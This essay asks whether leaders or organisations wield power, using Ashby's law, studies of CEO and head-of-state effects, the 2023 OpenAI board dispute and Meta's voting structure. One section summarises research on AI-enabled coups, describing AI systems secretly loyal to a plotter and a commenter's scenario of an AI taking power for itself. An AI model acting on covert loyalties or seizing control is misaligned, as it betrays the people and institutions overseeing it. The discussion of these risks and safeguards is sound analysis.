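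Historians debated how much leaders matter long before anyone asked the same question about corporations. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) places Leo Tolstoy at one extreme of the debate and Thomas Carlyle at the other. Tolstoy thought great men had almost no influence on the events they seemed to direct, while Carlyle thought they largely determined history.

Whether power lies with the organisation or with its leaders affects whom we blame for harm and how we try to prevent it. Suppose a firm keeps selling a heater that starts fires. If any chief executive would have sold it, dismissing the current one won't prevent more fires, but a law on thermostats might. If the chief executive insisted on selling it against her colleagues' advice, her successor might quickly withdraw it, and the firm mainly needs a board that can overrule its chief executive.

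### What Ashby's law says

Hillis, who takes the first view, based his claim that nobody controls a large corporation on the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. The law is about a regulator that tries to keep some outcome steady while disturbances push it around. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, writes it as

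V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of states something can be in, measured on a logarithmic scale. D is the disturbances, R is the regulator's possible responses, and E is the outcomes that matter to it. K is the variety that buffers absorb without a response, as a full warehouse absorbs a late delivery.

Suppose 64 kinds of trouble can hit the heater firm, and its chief executive has four responses. In powers of two, V(D) is 6 and V(R) is 2. Without buffers, V(E) is at least 4, so she can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 16. To get the same outcome every time, she would need at least 64 responses.

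The theorem is sound, but it doesn't prove what Hillis needs. It compares her responses with the disturbances that affect the outcomes she cares about, and it doesn't involve the firm's total number of states, on which he relied. If she only wants to stop the firm using a dangerous thermostat, she may need just one order and somebody to check what the purchasing department buys.

If four managers can each respond in four ways, together they have 256 combinations of responses, far more than their leader has alone. But their responses help her only if they use them for her purposes, and they may have purposes of their own. Ashby's law therefore supports the conclusion that a leader who wants to control much needs other people's help, which is a weaker conclusion than Hillis's. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to human institutions "more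 art than science", which seems fair, since nobody has counted a company's states.

Hillis also said that heads of state constantly express frustration at people who imagine a head of state can solve problems like this. That is better evidence, although leaders have an obvious reason to say so. When a listener called Hillis's picture horrifying, Hillis replied that he didn't think people had no influence over these systems.

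### What changes when the leader does

Economists have tried to measure how much individual leaders matter. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two of about 600 large American companies. If a manager buys up other businesses at one company and again at the next, the habit probably belongs to the manager. They first calculated how much of the variation in companies' behaviour they could explain from the company, the year and circumstances such as its size, then added the managers' identities to the calculation.

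| | Explained without managers | Explained with managers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Managers seem to matter, especially for acquisitions, though much less than all other factors combined. But companies don't choose managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar say they aren't estimating managers' causal effect. For example, a board that has already decided to buy up its rivals may hire a manager known for acquisitions.

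*Managers with and without Style* (2013) supports this explanation. It found that companies' policies changed no more than usual after a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the company. Larger changes came only after other departures, when the board may have wanted a change anyway.

Deaths are useful for measuring how much a leader matters because boards don't choose them. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives of American public companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around a sudden death, share prices hardly moved on average, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Shares fell by an average of 5.9% after the deaths of founders in the youngest third of chief executives, and rose by an average of 7% after the deaths of founders in the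 oldest third.

When a company's share price rose after its chief executive died, investors evidently thought it would do better under anyone the board was likely to choose next. He was replaceable in the sense that somebody else could have done the work, yet the shareholders had left him in the job until he died.

Investors' reactions predicted how the companies later fared. Over the next three years, those whose shares had fallen most failed more often than similar companies, and those whose shares had risen most failed less often.

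Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, are more sceptical about chief executives. They point out that some leaders will look good just because they served in good years. To allow for this, they shuffled the order in which each company's leaders served, while keeping the length of each leader's term, and checked whether the real order explained results better than the shuffled ones. For chief executives, it mostly did not. This is hard to reconcile with the share prices, although a share price reflects what investors expect over many years, while annual accounts are noisy.

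The evidence about national leaders is stronger. Jones and Olken examined 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times. In fact the variance of the changes was about 31% higher. They used this to estimate the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average:

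effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years. J is the ratio of the variance around deaths to its normal level, which is 1.312. The effect comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. A country that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% will be nearly 16% richer after a decade than it would have been.

Jones and Olken found an even larger effect, about 2.1 points, when they looked only at autocrats. Under Mao Zedong, for example, the Chinese economy grew by 1.7% a year over the period their data cover, and after his death it grew by 5.9% a year. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature constrained the leader. In democracies they found no effect.

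One country is weak evidence, and Easterly and Pennings (2020) warn in *Leader Value Added* that average growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor guide to the leader's contribution. They also found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a measurable effect. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test gave results closer to Jones and Olken's, with borderline evidence of an effect of about 2 points in countries that had always been autocracies and little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

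These studies measure what happens when one leader replaces another, which is not quite the same as measuring power. Every American president since Harry Truman has been able to order a nuclear strike, and none has done so. Someone who counted strikes would conclude that it makes no difference who is president. Likewise, if tobacco companies promoted only people who were happy to sell cigarettes, replacing one chief executive with another would change nothing, even if each could have closed a factory. Berry and Fowler make a similar point about democracies, which may choose leaders who are all about equally good.

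### Who ran OpenAI in November 2023

People sometimes find out who has power by fighting over it. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company. It had six members, including Altman, and four of them made the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. That day, four people could remove the head of one of the world's leading AI companies without asking its investors or staff.

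By Monday the board had much less power in practice. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss him three days earlier. The board still had all its legal authority and could have kept the company's name and models, but if the signatories had left, it would have had almost nobody who knew how to work on those models.

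Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of the four people who had dismissed him.

Altman's power in those five days came from employees who were prepared to leave with him, and Microsoft made their threat believable by offering them jobs. He held no shares in the company, and the board, of which he was a member, had acted without him. In that sense he was not a replaceable part. The board named one interim chief executive on Friday and another over the weekend, but neither appointment persuaded the staff to stay.

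The employees may have had other reasons, though. Many thought the board had behaved badly and hadn't explained itself. They also expected to sell some of their shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Some probably signed because everyone around them was signing. So we could also describe the week as an organisation getting rid of a board that threatened its growth, to Altman's benefit. To tell the two descriptions apart, we would need to know whether the staff would have followed him if it had cost them money.

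If AI agents had been doing the work of those 700 people, the letter would have been an empty threat. The board could have dismissed Altman and carried on with the same workforce, as long as it controlled the passwords. Automation strengthens whoever controls the AI agents, who may not be the chief executive.

### Founders who can't lose a vote

A board can't dismiss Mark Zuckerberg in the same way, because he can replace the board. Meta, which owns Facebook, has two kinds of shares. Those it sells to the public carry one vote each, and those that Zuckerberg holds carry ten. If someone owns a fraction f of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and everybody else's shares have one, that person's share of the votes is

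10f / (10f + 1 − f)

Meta's recent filings with the American securities regulator show that Zuckerberg holds between 13 and 14% of the shares. At 13.6%, the formula gives him 61% of the votes, close to the figure in the filings. Under this arrangement, he needs just over an eleventh of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. Meta tells investors that he can decide any shareholder vote, including the election of directors. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has voted the proposal down.

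This complicates Hillis's example of Facebook, which he said had helped conspiracy-theory groups to form though nobody at the company had decided that it should. He may well have been right about how it started, but Facebook's leaders could have done more about it for several years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that one of Facebook's own researchers had found in 2016 that 64% of the people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendation tools. Facebook banned groups devoted to QAnon, one of the largest conspiracy theories, in October 2020.

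Zuckerberg's votes protect him from his shareholders, but he can't make people use a product they dislike, and his engineers can leave, as Altman's nearly did. Like every other head of a large organisation so far, he still needs his staff.

### Leaders who no longer need people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators have depended on other people to fight for them and run their governments. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the Soviet Union, and failed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and that a small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a country.

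The argument is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at things like military strategy, weapons development and breaking into computers. It gives three reasons why such systems would make coups easier:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only her.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody who helps to build a system could make it serve him covertly, and it might still do so after a government had put it to work.
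- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a government or an AI company could have the only systems of this quality, and so could plan better than everyone who might oppose them.

Davidson told Robert Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, that a coup might take three forms. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, or a private group could build its own automated force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the courts, elections and other institutions that limit her. The last form needs the fewest robots, because she already lawfully commands the police and the army, and each step may look like ordinary politics.

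In terms of Ashby's law, AI agents would multiply a leader's possible responses as managers do, but managers, unlike AI agents, can keep some of those responses for themselves.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Buying from several suppliers is probably the simplest of these measures. If one supplier's model is secretly loyal to a plotter, the plotter controls only the systems that run on that model. Having several suppliers does little against a president who gives orders openly, unless at least one supplier's models refuse them.

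Some of the other safeguards have drawbacks. A president would find it harder to outmanoeuvre a legislature and courts that had AI as good as hers, but giving more people access to a system that is good at breaking into computers makes it more likely that one of them is a criminal. Closer government oversight would help restrain the head of an AI company, but it would also give officials more access to the most capable systems, and Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Rules requiring AI systems to obey the law may fail when they matter most, because both sides in a coup usually claim to be the lawful government.

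The most obvious objection is that the argument depends on machines that don't exist yet. Software can't guard a palace or arrest a judge, and as long as soldiers and police officers do these things, they can refuse. Automating an army would also take years, and people would see it happening. Davidson and colleagues could reply that the rules have to be in place before the army is automated, because the people who might insist on them will have less power to do so afterwards.

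A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI has goals of its own, it could take power for itself. This risk might deter a plotter who understood it, but an attempted coup could still end with nobody in control of the AI. The commenter therefore thinks that such attempts would make an AI takeover more likely.

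### Many hands

Leaders who still depend on thousands of people can spread the blame among them. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

Suppose one of the firm's heaters burns down a house. The call handler, the designer of her form, the engineer, the engineer's manager and the directors all helped keep the heater on sale, but none of them did anything much like arson.

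Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a real choice. He rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody. The chief executive may have had no way of knowing, and blaming the call handler as much as the directors doesn't show who should have acted differently. On Thompson's test, the manager who cut four pages to a paragraph may deserve more blame than either the call handler or the chief executive, depending on what he left out.

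Wells Fargo shows that investigators can do this in a large organisation, though it took years. John Stumpf, its chief executive during the scandal, agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division that opened the false accounts, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. The bank had dismissed 5,300 employees long before either penalty.

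That order of events is a good reason to be suspicious when a leader blames the system. Calling a company a machine can make its conduct seem beyond anyone's control, which a chief executive may find as convenient as saying that her rivals leave her no choice. But the comparison doesn't have to excuse anyone. A man who drives a car knowing that its brakes are failing can't defend himself by saying that the car is a machine. By 2004 Wells Fargo's own investigators had, in effect, warned the people running its retail division that its system was failing.

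The excuse is better where nobody knew, or where no single person could have changed the result. In List and Pettit's example of the electrocution guard, the workers' company reached a decision that all three workers thought was wrong. If a procedure like that led to a death, each person might honestly say they had followed the rules and judged their own question carefully. Philip Pettit argued in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) that we should hold the company itself responsible in such cases, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that nobody was ever held responsible. A fine would give the company's members a reason to change the procedure. But it shouldn't replace punishment for individuals who knew what was happening, since shareholders usually pay the fine and may have known less than anyone.

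If one person directs a workforce of AI agents, much of this difficulty disappears. There may be a record of every instruction and no human subordinates to share the blame. But a court would still need witnesses willing to testify and police officers willing to arrest him, and he might have replaced those people with AI agents too.
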